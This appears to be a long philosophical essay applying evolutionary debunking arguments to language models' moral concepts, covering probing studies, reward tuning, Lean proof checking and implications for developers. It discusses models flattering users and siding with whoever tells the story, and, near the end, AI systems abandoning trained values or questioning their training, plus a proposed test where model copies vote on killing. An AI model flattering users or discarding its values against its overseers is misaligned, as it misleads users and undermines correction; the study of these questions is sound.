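Gampel objects that a society might also thrive because its members hold a false belief, such as that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, and many societies seem to have done so. Copp could answer that a society needs peace with its neighbours, but a powerful society can often rob a weak one without risking its own peace. He would then have to accept either that the belief about outsiders was true in such societies or that thriving is a poor sign of moral truth. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) also take moral facts to be facts about cooperation, and they think evolution vindicates our moral beliefs at most in part, which seems to be the most a theory of this kind can offer.

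According to *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Street replies that Copp relies on his own moral intuitions and so hasn't avoided her argument. As Barbosa (2019) summarizes her position in *Entre Cila e Caríbdis*, Copp either fails to escape the dilemma or escapes it by giving up the claim that morality objectively binds us. Selection may well have helped us to track the facts about what a village needs. But a man who takes too much water can agree that his village needs a rule limiting water use and still ask why he should follow it.

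Copp could accept that his theory survives Street's argument because it claims less than the theories Street set out to refute. Gampel reports that, on Copp's view, moral claims recommend and forbid things by their content, but morality doesn't provide objective or overriding reasons to obey. The theory would still be a form of moral realism in the strict sense, provided that a society's needs don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

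### Testing which property a model tracks

Some naturalists identify wrongness with damage to welfare and others with damage to cooperation. A hermit who starves his cat harms its welfare but may not affect how well anyone cooperates. A passenger who rides a half-empty train without a ticket doesn't noticeably harm anyone, but the railway couldn't run if everyone did it. Researchers could give a model many stories of both kinds and measure how strongly each activates the model's pattern for wrongness. They should also include stories about harmful practices that writers of the training text rarely condemned, because the pattern might only track condemnation.

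The results would show which property the concept follows, and people could interpret them without settling a moral question. But suppose the pattern responds to the starving cat and not to the passenger. A naturalist who equates wrongness with harm would approve, while a follower of Copp would say the model had missed something. People would have to use their own moral judgments to decide between them. A naturalist who vouches for a model's concept has therefore already assumed an answer to Street's question about which natural property is the moral one.

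A naturalist might try to avoid this by holding that the concept's causes determine what it is about. On Boyd's theory, a term refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons object with the story of Moral Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that moral terms are regulated by duties there and, in their story, by the consequences of acts here. If people from the two planets argued about killing one person to save five, Boyd's theory seems to imply that they would be talking about different properties and wouldn't really disagree, but most of us think they would disagree.

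The disagreement between Talkie and GPT-5.5 makes the story less fanciful. If different properties regulate the two models' use of "wrong", each model's claims might be true of its own property. Street doesn't count a view as realist if it lets a community's attitudes determine which natural property is the moral one, because the two communities would then mean different things by their moral words and wouldn't really be disagreeing.

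Timothy Williamson defends Boyd against her, arguing that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on minds. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees, but argues that this leaves open what to do. A visitor could know that we ought to kill the one, and that in the other planet's sense of "ought" we ought not to, and still have to decide whether to do it. Similarly, a user who gets opposite advice from two models would still have to choose whose advice to follow, even if she knew exactly which property each model was tracking.

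### Whose attitudes count

Constructivists hold that there is no moral truth independent of our attitudes, so evolution cannot have led those attitudes away from it. Street writes that before life began "nothing was valuable", and that creatures came to value things because those that did tended to survive. A constructivist could give a similar account of training, but would have to say whose attitudes matter, since a chatbot has makers and users and may have attitudes of its own.

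In the kind of constructivism Street uses as an illustration, an agent's reasons depend on which of its own judgments would survive reflection. If a model has attitudes, training gave it a starting set, much as natural selection did for us, and that origin wouldn't discredit them. The same would be true of a system that engineers trained to extract helium. If its judgment that it should produce helium survived reflection, it would have reason to do so, but nobody else would. A model that is right about its own reasons may therefore be no help to a person who asks about hers.

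The developers' attitudes influence the model more than other people's do, but this kind of constructivist has no grounds for treating those attitudes as authoritative for anyone else. For example, a woman in Lagos who asks whether she should lend her brother money isn't asking what a developer in San Francisco would conclude on reflection.

Her own attitudes are a better candidate. On Peter Railton's account of a person's good, for example, what is good for Ann is roughly what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street classifies the account as antirealist, because a large enough change in Ann's attitudes would change what is good for her. On this account, a chatbot would advise Ann well if its advice matched what she would want if she were fully informed. Researchers could get evidence about this, for instance by asking her again when she knows more. The debunker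 can still ask whether training favoured accuracy about Ann, but that is a question about psychology, which researchers can investigate without answering Street.

On this view, if a bigot's attitudes would survive his own reflection, a chatbot would be correct to tell him that he has reason to shun his neighbours, but few developers would want to build one that told him this.

Raters' immediate approval can differ greatly from their approval after reflection. Suppose, as before, that 73 of 100 raters prefer the answer that a man did nothing wrong in refusing to visit his sick father, so that a tuned model clears him about 88 percent of the time. After hearing from the father and imagining themselves in his place, only 40 still prefer it. If developers tune a second copy of the starting model on these later preferences, with β still at 0.5, the difference in reward is ln(40 ÷ 60), or about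 −0.41. Dividing by β gives odds of e^(−0.81), or about 0.44 to 1, so the model clears him about 31 percent of the time.

A constructivist can say that the second model is closer to the moral truth, and can criticise training on immediate approval as severely as any realist. But she can't treat the 40 percent as final, because another conversation with the son might change it again.

### Reasoning with evolved beliefs

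Many realists think people can correct their evolved beliefs by reflecting on them. Street had compared selection to winds and tides that carry a boat off course, and these realists reply that a sailor with a compass can steer. Derek Parfit's suggestion that selection made us responsive to reasons supports this reply, if we can also respond to reasons that were of no use to our ancestors. William FitzPatrick argues that moral reflection can be autonomous, following its own standards rather than evolved inclinations. Michael Huemer argues that societies with different traditions have moved towards liberal values, and he thinks the best explanation is that people have recognised that those values are objectively correct.

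Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she objects that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, together with non-evaluative facts. If selection contaminated all our values, it also contaminated the ones we use to assess the others. McKay's *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023) likewise argues that moral reflection is not autonomous.

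Street also argues that making our values consistent isn't enough, since countless false systems of values are consistent too. In a passage that *Moral lottery* (2011) discusses, she compares the realist to someone who thinks she has won a lottery only because she entered it. When asked why our system should be among the true ones, the realist can only repeat that it is.

Reflection can remove some errors even if selection shaped every value we have. People defended slavery partly with false claims about the abilities of the enslaved, and evidence against those claims weakened the defence without any new moral premise. Logic can also expose inconsistencies. Suppose a man believes that equal suffering matters equally, that pigs suffer as much as dogs, and that farming pigs is fine but farming dogs for the same purpose would be monstrous. If only suffering is relevant, these beliefs can't all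 be true. But logic alone can't settle whether he should reject pig farming or accept dog farming. For that he needs a value he can trust, and the realist has to hope that selection didn't distort them all.

Huemer's historical argument does not support this hope, because moral insight is not the only good explanation of the trend. People may also adopt liberal values because they benefit from them or want to imitate rich countries that already hold them. The reply from reflection is therefore strongest if selection distorted only part of our morality, as Levy and Levy's evidence about culture suggests, but it is weak against someone who already accepts that selection distorted nearly all of it.

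### A model rewarded for arguing well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested at Google DeepMind whether a small model, Gemma-4 4B, would judge better if training rewarded it for good moral reasoning. They used a larger model to extract 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They kept the 156 for which a logic solver confirmed that the two duties, as encoded, could be fulfilled separately but not together.

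For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight answers from each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. For each set of eight, the same model then compared the quality of the arguments in all 28 pairs of answers, judging each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the winning kinds of answer more likely, and because the same network wrote and judged the answers, training also changed the judge.

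The researchers then tested the model on other moral problems.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

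The model became more decisive and more consistent, but no better at resisting the person asking, and slightly worse at fables. It also used "must" and "should" more and "because" less on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first, and "must" and "should" were among the features it rewarded most when judging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the premise in the user's question is the easiest one to use.

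Two variations gave similar results. One used dilemmas from a model instead of from novels, and in the other, training also adjusted the model's private reasoning. Both were about as consistent as the main version but sided with the storyteller more often, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. The figures for framing are the least certain. When a larger Gemma model judged the same replies, the original model's rate of accepting the user's framing was 54.3 percent instead of 5.2 percent, though the rate still rose with training.

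This experiment is weaker evidence for Street's argument than it seems, although it does look like a small-scale case of her argument, since the model had only its own judgment with which to improve its judgment. The researchers told the model which framework to argue from, so the training exercised advocacy rather than deciding what to believe, and advocacy can improve without judgment improving. They also used only one small model and trained each version once. The study does establish that a model may be consistent simply because it has learned to sound confident.

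### What would count as reasoning past training

A model that gives up a verdict it learned in training hasn't necessarily reasoned its way past it, because a pliable model will give up almost anything if a user pushes. Researchers could measure the difference:

gap = P(changes verdict | good argument) − P(changes verdict | bad argument)

The bad arguments should be as long and forceful as the good ones but contain a step that doesn't follow, so telling them apart requires logic rather than moral opinion. Half of each kind should argue for the verdict raters would like. The nine chat models in the earlier study of pressure distinguished correct from incorrect pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. Those models had to resist pressure rather than assess arguments, so they might do better on this test.

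A large gap would show that a model responds to reasoning. To show that reasoning had taken it beyond its training text, researchers could use a time-limited model. Talkie, for example, disapproved of marriage between people of different races on the grounds that such marriages fail. Researchers could give it records showing that such couples were as happy as others, and see whether its verdict changed. They should also try records showing the opposite. If Talkie approved of the marriages either way, the evidence about happiness didn't produce the change. If only the favourable records changed its verdict, and it then kept to the new one when users objected without offering new facts, that would be fairly good evidence of reasoning.

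It would be better still if Talkie also revised other verdicts that rested on similar mistakes, without being prompted. The researchers would also have to search its training text for the same argument, because Talkie might have repeated it from a forgotten pamphlet instead of working it out independently.

Street could accept all this and point out that Talkie had used one value from its training to overturn another. If Talkie changed its mind because the couples were happy, its concern for their happiness would still have come from the people who wrote its training text. That is true, but a person or a model that gave up every value it had been taught would have nothing left to reason from. A realist can claim only that some inherited values are sound enough to correct the others.

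## Whether the argument also undermines mathematical and empirical concepts

Language models learned their concepts of rivers and prime numbers in much the same way as their concept of cruelty. The prediction loss has no term for where a river runs or for what is wrong. According to the overgeneralisation objection, if that is enough to debunk a model's moral concepts, it also debunks the model's geographical concepts, even though chatbots describe the course of the Danube well. A debunker must either accept that all of a model's concepts are worthless, which is hard to believe, or find a relevant difference between morality and other subjects. Philosophers have been looking for a similar difference in the human case for decades.

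### Plantinga and the tiger

Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that evolution threatens all our beliefs if naturalism is true. By naturalism he meant, roughly, the view that there is no God or anything like God, which is different from naturalism about morality. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and Plantinga pointed out that false beliefs can produce it too. His example is Paul, a prehistoric man who runs away whenever he sees a tiger. Paul escapes if he thinks the tiger will eat him, but he also escapes if he thinks it is a friendly cat that he would like to pet, and that the best way to pet it is to run away from it.

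Plantinga concluded that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds produce mostly true beliefs is low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts both would then have no reason to trust any of her beliefs, including her beliefs in naturalism and evolution.

Paul's case is less worrying than it looks, because he would need a different strange belief for every danger he met, and it would be remarkable if they all happened to keep him alive. A man who knows what tigers do and wants to live can also act sensibly in situations that none of his ancestors faced. Evan Fales adds that a brain state represents heat only if heat causes it, so a mind whose states had nothing to do with the world would have no beliefs about it, rather than false ones. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober object that Plantinga must undermine even the modest claim that a fair minority of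 our beliefs are true, not just the claim that at least 90 percent are.

Darwin had a similar worry about certain subjects, but not about science. In an 1881 letter, he agreed that the universe was not the result of chance, but doubted whether anyone could trust such convictions in a mind that had developed from those of lower animals. A debunker of moral concepts also wants to doubt selectively, and needs a principle that justifies doing so.

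A person who debunks a model's concepts doesn't refute herself the way Plantinga's naturalist does, because she reasons with her own concepts, not the model's. A chatbot would refute itself in that way if it concluded from its training history that all its concepts were worthless, because it would need those concepts to understand what "training history" means.

### Two lions and one plus one

Joyce wants to debunk morality but keep arithmetic. He accepts that his argument would be refuted if it also showed that we are unjustified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. But he thinks arithmetic is different. We can explain how moral beliefs helped our ancestors without assuming that the beliefs are true, but he says we have no idea how the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped them unless it was true.

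Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, tests this with two lions, one to the left of some bushes and one to the right. A creature that believes 1 + 1 = 2 is more likely to stay hidden than one that believes 1 + 1 = 0, which may walk out and get eaten. The explanation seems to require that one and one really do make two. But "1 + 1 = 2" is a claim about numbers, and the careless creature's problem is lions. The relevant truth is that if there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions. Logicians can express this without mentioning numbers. "There is exactly one F", for example, becomes

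∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x))

We can say that there is exactly one F without referring to numbers, by saying that something is F and anything that is F is that same thing. So we can explain why the mathematical belief was useful without assuming any truths about numbers, just as Street explained why returning favours was useful without assuming that we ought to return them.

Critics have objected that a truth about lions can't explain why the same belief also helps with cliffs and berries. Clarke-Doane suggests replacing that truth with a logical principle that covers all properties at once, but he grants that many philosophers find our knowledge of such logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He also mentions avoiding this problem by using a template that anyone can fill in with lions or berries.

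His second reply doesn't depend on the first. Even if every explanation of our arithmetical beliefs implied that those beliefs were true, this would not explain why they match the mathematical facts. Every explanation implies every truth of logic, but it is not trivial to show that our logical beliefs are reliable, as it would be if such an implication were enough.

Clarke-Doane concludes that debunking arguments undermine our mathematical beliefs if they undermine our moral ones. He also argued in an earlier paper, *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), that the evolutionary challenge applies equally to realism about mathematics. But both sets of beliefs may survive if modal security is true.

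He seems right that Joyce's argument doesn't separate the two subjects. But the lion example also suggests a practical difference. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how many tiles she needs for 7 rows of 8. Logical truths about tiles guarantee that 56 will be enough, whether or not the number 56 exists as an abstract object. If she asks whether it is wrong to read her partner's messages, she is asking about more than how people would react. Most uses of arithmetic don't depend on the facts that a debunker doubts, but moral questions are usually about those facts.

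### Reasons for belief

Street's dilemma concerns reasons for action, but there are also reasons for belief. For example, the lack of water on the moon is a reason to believe that nobody lives there. The lecture handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street. If her argument shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it shows the same about reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to think that what we have reason to believe depends on what we value.

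Street accepts this conclusion. She distinguishes the claim that the moon's lack of water makes life there less likely from the claim that the lack of water is *therefore* a reason to believe that nobody lives there. She then imagines Ben, who accepts the claim about likelihood but counts only amusing considerations as reasons for belief. Ben may say "There is intelligent life on the moon", but Street denies that he believes it, because believing something is partly a matter of treating evidence about it as a reason. So nobody who has beliefs can be badly wrong about whether evidence provides reasons, and Street infers that the truth about this depends on our attitudes.

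According to the handout, this argument contains a mistake. To have beliefs about the moon, Ben must respond to evidence about the moon in the normal way. But Street needs to show that he couldn't believe that the general principle "evidence provides reasons" is false. To believe that, he only has to respond normally to evidence about the principle. He might weigh what respected philosophers have said about it and sincerely conclude that it is false. So he can be wrong about the principle, and Street has to fall back on her original dilemma, with all the objections to it.

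A debunker of trained concepts can avoid most of this dispute by making claims only about likelihood, as in the definition of debunking strength. People can test how well a model judges what makes a claim likely. If it gives horoscopes a lot of weight, its forecasts will be wrong more often. No such test can show that we *ought* to believe what is likely, so that part of the model's concept of a good reason is as exposed to debunking as its concept of wrongness, but someone who only wants an accurate forecast doesn't need that part.

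### How the world corrects writers

Many seventeenth-century European maps showed California as an island. Mapmakers copied the mistake from one another, much as a model copies its training text. But travellers could reach California on foot, and after some did, mapmakers eventually corrected their maps.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that in each generation writers replace a fraction *a* of the false claims about a subject with true ones, and a fraction *b* of the true claims with false ones. Over many generations, the share of claims that are true approaches

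a ÷ (a + b)

If writers correct 20 percent of a subject's false claims and make 1 percent of its true ones false in each round of revision, about 95 percent of the claims end up true, even if nearly all were false at first. If both rates are 20 percent, the share of true claims approaches 50 percent, no matter how much writers revise. A subject's history of revision is therefore evidence of accuracy only if people are more likely to change a claim when it is false.

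In geography, people are clearly more likely to correct a false belief than to abandon a true one, because ships run aground when their captains trust bad charts. A language model can't test a chart this way, but it learns from text that people have corrected after such accidents. The moral debunker claims that we have no reason to think people correct false moral beliefs more often than they abandon true ones. People have revised their moral beliefs a great deal, but natural selection, fashion and self-interest could all produce revisions that have nothing to do with the truth.

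### Maps, dates and game boards

A model can also learn facts that no single sentence in its training text states, because those facts affect many sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded their activations. They then trained a simple probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in position among places around the world that were left out of its training, but only about 36 percent within New York City. A similar probe estimated when historical figures died.

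In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) also tested whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. They trained a network to predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. The network saw only lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games and had no information about the board or the rules. Its predicted moves were legal about 99.99 percent of the time, and probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a disc of the other colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

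These results refute a crude version of the debunking argument. Training favoured the network's representation of the board only because it lowered the loss, yet the representation matches the board. It does so because the position determined which moves could appear next in the list.

A network can recover only what helped to produce the text it was trained on. The network could recover the board because the board helped to produce the lists of moves. Wrongness helped to produce moral writing only if it has effects, so the results are less encouraging for a moral realist than they may seem.

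Other experiments show that a model can perform well with an incoherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. When the researchers forced a network to take a detour at about 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random journeys handled detours much better, presumably because those journeys had covered corners that efficient drivers avoid.

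One of their tests can be adapted to moral concepts. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same next turns after both. Similarly, if two stories describe the same quarrel, a model with a coherent concept of fault should blame the same person in both. Many chatbots fail this test. A moral concept might therefore work well in everyday cases and fail in unusual ones, as the taxi network failed on detours. This would make the concept unreliable, but it wouldn't support the off-track premise, since the taxi network's map was wrong in places even though real streets had shaped every journey it learned from.

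### Proof checkers

A model first learns mathematics from text, so what it learns at that stage depends on whether the writers were right. Krestnikov's networks favored false solutions when most of the solutions in their training data followed the same false rule. Human arithmetic is mostly sound because shopkeepers and engineers notice errors, so a model that learned arithmetic from their writing benefits from their corrections, as it does with geography.

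A reward that a program can check removes some of this dependence. In Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and notes that a program can check the answers in both subjects.

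Training with a proof checker selects *for* correctness in Sober's sense, which training on prediction or approval does not. The checker rewards a proof exactly when it is valid given the axioms, regardless of whether people find it convincing or expected the theorem to be true. The off-track premise is therefore false for a concept of logical consequence learned in this way.

AI models have gone well beyond the mathematics in their training text. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. That proof followed an argument that mathematicians had published in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no published proof to follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it and of a more general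 version, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) checked it himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

We can trust these proofs without trusting the model's concepts. If random typing had produced the 17 million lines, they would prove the Riemann hypothesis just as well. This is an extreme case of Kahane's point about Marx, that a source's history doesn't matter once we can assess the reasons it gives. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Lean checks establish the result without explaining the proof. But random typing would never have produced these proofs, so success on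 this scale is strong evidence that the model has a good grasp of what follows from what, although it doesn't reveal how much of that grasp came from checkable rewards and how much from text.

A checker can't determine whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

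for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so this is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person has to notice the problem, and also has to check that a proof is about the right theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 cases out of 290 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. People have confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis is stated correctly.

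Even in mathematics, people connect the formal symbols with their intended meanings. They face the same task when they ask whether a pattern in a network is about wrongness or only about condemnation, but wrongness and condemnation are much harder to tell apart than Fermat's theorem and its faulty version.

### What a checker takes for granted

Alpöge's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice. In its usual form, this axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, it is possible to choose one member from each, even without a rule for choosing. Training with Lean would reward proofs that relied on the axiom even if it were false. A debunker can therefore concede that a model tracks what follows from the axioms and still question whether the axioms are true.

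Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, thinks our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral ones to be self-evident or provable. But he protects the axioms with pluralism, the view that mathematical reality is so rich that some part of it fits whichever side we take in a dispute over them. For example, the parallel postulate of Euclid's geometry implies that through a point beside a straight line there is exactly one line parallel to it. In other geometries this is false. As pure mathematics, neither kind of geometry is mistaken, because they describe different structures. Clarke-Doane would treat a dispute over the axiom of choice in the same way.

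If he is right, a model trained on one consistent set of axioms has learned about one part of mathematics and not another, so it can't have missed the truth by learning the wrong set. If he is wrong and only one set of axioms is true, the axioms are exposed to debunking much as basic moral principles are.

They are not equally exposed, however, because many axioms have consequences that we can check in other ways. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

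σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. If Lean's axioms allowed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis were false, some number would break this rule, and a computer could in principle find it by ordinary arithmetic. No finite search can prove the axioms safe, but one could expose a bad axiom of this kind. An axiom about enormous infinite sets with no consequences for whole numbers could not be caught this way, and pluralism is most attractive for axioms like that.

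### Looking for a moral checker

Consistency is the simplest candidate for a moral checker. For a pluralist about mathematics, it is nearly all that an axiom needs. But it isn't enough in ethics, because a bigot's views can be consistent. Nor can we treat each consistent moral system as true of its own part of reality, as the pluralist does with mathematics. If one system permits eating meat and another forbids it, a person still has to decide whether to eat it. Clarke-Doane agrees that practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical ones don't. He thinks this is because practical questions are not about facts, so a moral realist can't use his defense of mathematics to defend morality.

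Evidence about consequences can correct some moral beliefs. Talkie assumed that spanking prevents a child from doing worse, and researchers can study whether it does. But evidence that a moral rule makes people miserable counts against the rule only if misery is bad, so the test uses one moral belief to check another.

A realist can reply that we also use arithmetic to check arithmetic, since we need it to see that 28 is less than 28.3. That is fair, but practical results also check arithmetic. Children counting apples and engineers building bridges keep getting results that agree with it, and a builder who gets it wrong runs out of tiles. Moral principles have no equivalent check, unless naturalists are right that wrongness consists in something like damage to a village's needs. In that case, a drought could show that a principle was mistaken.

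Agreement after reflection is perhaps the closest thing to a proof checker that developers could build into training. They could reward a model only when people who start from very different views and have heard the best objections come to accept its argument. This would be better than rewarding the first answer a rater likes. But unlike a proof checker, whose result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, this method would also reward an argument that persuades everyone because they share a prejudice.

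There is some evidence that models improve less where no program can check their answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Newsroom America reports similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

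Models are weak at scoring philosophical arguments, a task closer to moral reasoning than most tests of AI, so their weakness here is a reason for caution about their moral arguments. It isn't evidence that there are no facts for them to learn. Models are also weak at predicting whether a line of research will succeed, which is a factual question, partly because the answer takes a long time to arrive. Developers have no automatic test for good research ideas or for moral concepts, so a debunker can't argue from the lack of a test alone that moral concepts are off track.

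### Which concepts a debunker can single out

The best principle for selective debunking is that a trained concept loses credibility to the extent that its sources would have favoured errors as readily as truths. These sources include the training reward and whatever corrected the people who wrote the text. The principle discredits Rosie's feelings about helium. It doesn't discredit a model's map of Europe, because travellers corrected the maps, or its grasp of valid proof, because a checker rejected failed proofs.

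Korman and Locke's explanatory principle may threaten pure mathematics as well as morality. A debunker who wants to spare mathematics would do better to ask whether errors would have been detected, since a failed proof or a wrong sum can reveal a false theorem regardless of what numbers are.

Vavova's objection to demanding independent evidence also applies to this principle. The objection is a serious problem for debunking human beliefs, but it has little force against debunking a model's beliefs, because people can usually check those independently. For example, a woman who doubts a chatbot's geography can look out of a train window, and she has no special reason to doubt her eyes. Moral concepts are the exception, because she can check them only against her own moral judgment, which debunkers also have an argument against.

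The principle casts doubt on some empirical beliefs as well as moral ones. People's motives are hard to observe, so writers can be wrong about them for a long time. Kumar and colleagues trained networks on conflicting accounts of motives, and each network treated its own account as true. A debunker who accepts the principle should therefore trust a model's beliefs about motives less than its beliefs about geography. Among moral views, the principle least undermines those that rest on claims about what happens to people, such as Talkie's view of spanking. It most undermines those that rest on no such claims, such as the view that we owe our own children more than we owe strangers.

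Realists can try to show that when people revise their moral principles, they correct errors more often than they introduce them. Realists who think wrongness consists partly in suffering can point to the complaints of people who suffer under bad rules. If they instead think moral facts have no effects, they must rely on reflection alone, and Street's objection to that reply still stands.

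## What follows for relying on a model's moral judgments

People already ask chatbots whether they have behaved badly, and developers have to give chatbots some values. Neither group can wait for philosophers to agree about debunking arguments. Dale and Saad set out what the evolutionary argument implies for developers, and much of what they say also applies to people who consult a model.

### Choosing values that an argument might debunk

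A developer who wants to give an AI system the right values assumes that there are such values and that people can know them. According to the most ambitious debunking argument, our values are deeply mistaken and we can't correct them. If this is right, the developer's task is hopeless. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because choosing that goal is itself a value judgment.

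Dale and Saad argue that even an unsound argument can make a difference. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct, but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that the ambitious argument works. Intuitively, she shouldn't simply go ahead and build those values into the system. Suppose she thinks the argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, she should be 50 percent confident in a certain value, and if it isn't, 95 percent. Her overall confidence should be

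0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 95% = 81.5%

Philosophers disagree about what she should do next. On one view, she should follow whichever moral theory she finds most credible, so she might change nothing. On another, she should weigh each theory by how likely it is and how much is at stake if it is true, and avoid acts that would be terrible on one theory even if she thinks that theory fairly unlikely. The second view seems more sensible, but it requires her to compare the stakes across theories, and it isn't clear how to do that.

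Street and Joyce make global debunking arguments, which target all our values in some domain, such as morality. Local debunking arguments target a particular set of values. François Jaquet, for instance, argues that our bias towards our own species comes from tribalism and is unjustified. Dale and Saad think global arguments are more threatening but arguably less plausible, since rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than overhauling so many beliefs.

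Local arguments are also easier to act on. They can give a developer reason to drop some values from her list, or to ignore preferences that rest on hostility to outsiders. Evidence that a chatbot flatters users gives her reason to distrust it when it tells users they did nothing wrong, but she can still use its other judgments. A global argument against the chatbot's moral concepts shows only that any of its moral judgments may be wrong.

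### When a system meets the argument itself

A system with good values might lose them after encountering a debunking argument. Developers could try to remove such arguments from its training text, but their premises appear in too much of it. A capable system might also notice that the arguments were missing and infer that someone had hidden a good reason to change its values.

Training a system to accept some debunking arguments has risks too. A system that learns to reject favouritism towards its own group might also reject the importance of friends and family. It might even question its own training, since people chose its initial values and people often influence others for reasons unconnected with truth. The system would then be making an argument close to the restated one.

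Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err towards changing its values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas responding correctly to a debunking argument wouldn't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They favour systems that people can correct, such as ones that ask for approval before doing anything with high stakes. Caution also makes sense because undercutting a belief doesn't support its opposite. If a system learns that its belief that killing is wrong has a dubious origin, it gains no reason to think that killing is right.

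Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest training three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian (who judges acts by their effect on overall well-being), a deontologist (who judges them by moral rules) and a defender of common-sense morality. The members would see invented evidence that our belief in the badness of early death evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the victim was imaginary, and a single vote against would prevent the killing.

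If each of the three members had a 10 percent chance of voting for the killing and their errors were independent, all three would vote for it once in a thousand votes. If they shared the same error, all three would vote for it once in ten. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, so a parliament would be safer with members that learned from different texts. The parliament also relies on inaction being fairly harmless, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is not true of a car on a motorway.

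### When a verdict adds evidence

How much a chatbot's moral verdict should change someone's mind depends partly on what she already knows. In the earlier worked example, people are right about moral questions 80 percent of the time and a model copies their answers with 90 percent accuracy. If a woman has no idea what people think about reading a partner's messages, the model's verdict that it is wrong should raise her confidence in that view from 50 to 74 percent. If she knows that people condemn it, she should already be 80 percent confident, and the model's agreement should not change that, because it only repeats human opinion.

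A model's moral verdict gives a user new evidence when it draws on something she didn't have, such as the experience of people she has never met or a fact about the consequences. Disagreement with common opinion doesn't show that a verdict does this. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models from all the major providers departed further from the average judgments of American adults, although its samples of questions and answers were small. Those departures could come from better reasoning, unrepresentative writers in the training text, or the tastes of raters.

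Someone who asks a model about a disagreement with her partner should discount its verdict if the raters' approval would explain it whether or not it was true. She can check for this by retelling the story from her partner's side in a new conversation, and by reversing the question. If the verdict changes to suit whoever is asking, the debunking argument applies at nearly full strength. If it stays the same, she has ruled out flattery of the person asking, but not a prejudice that the raters shared.

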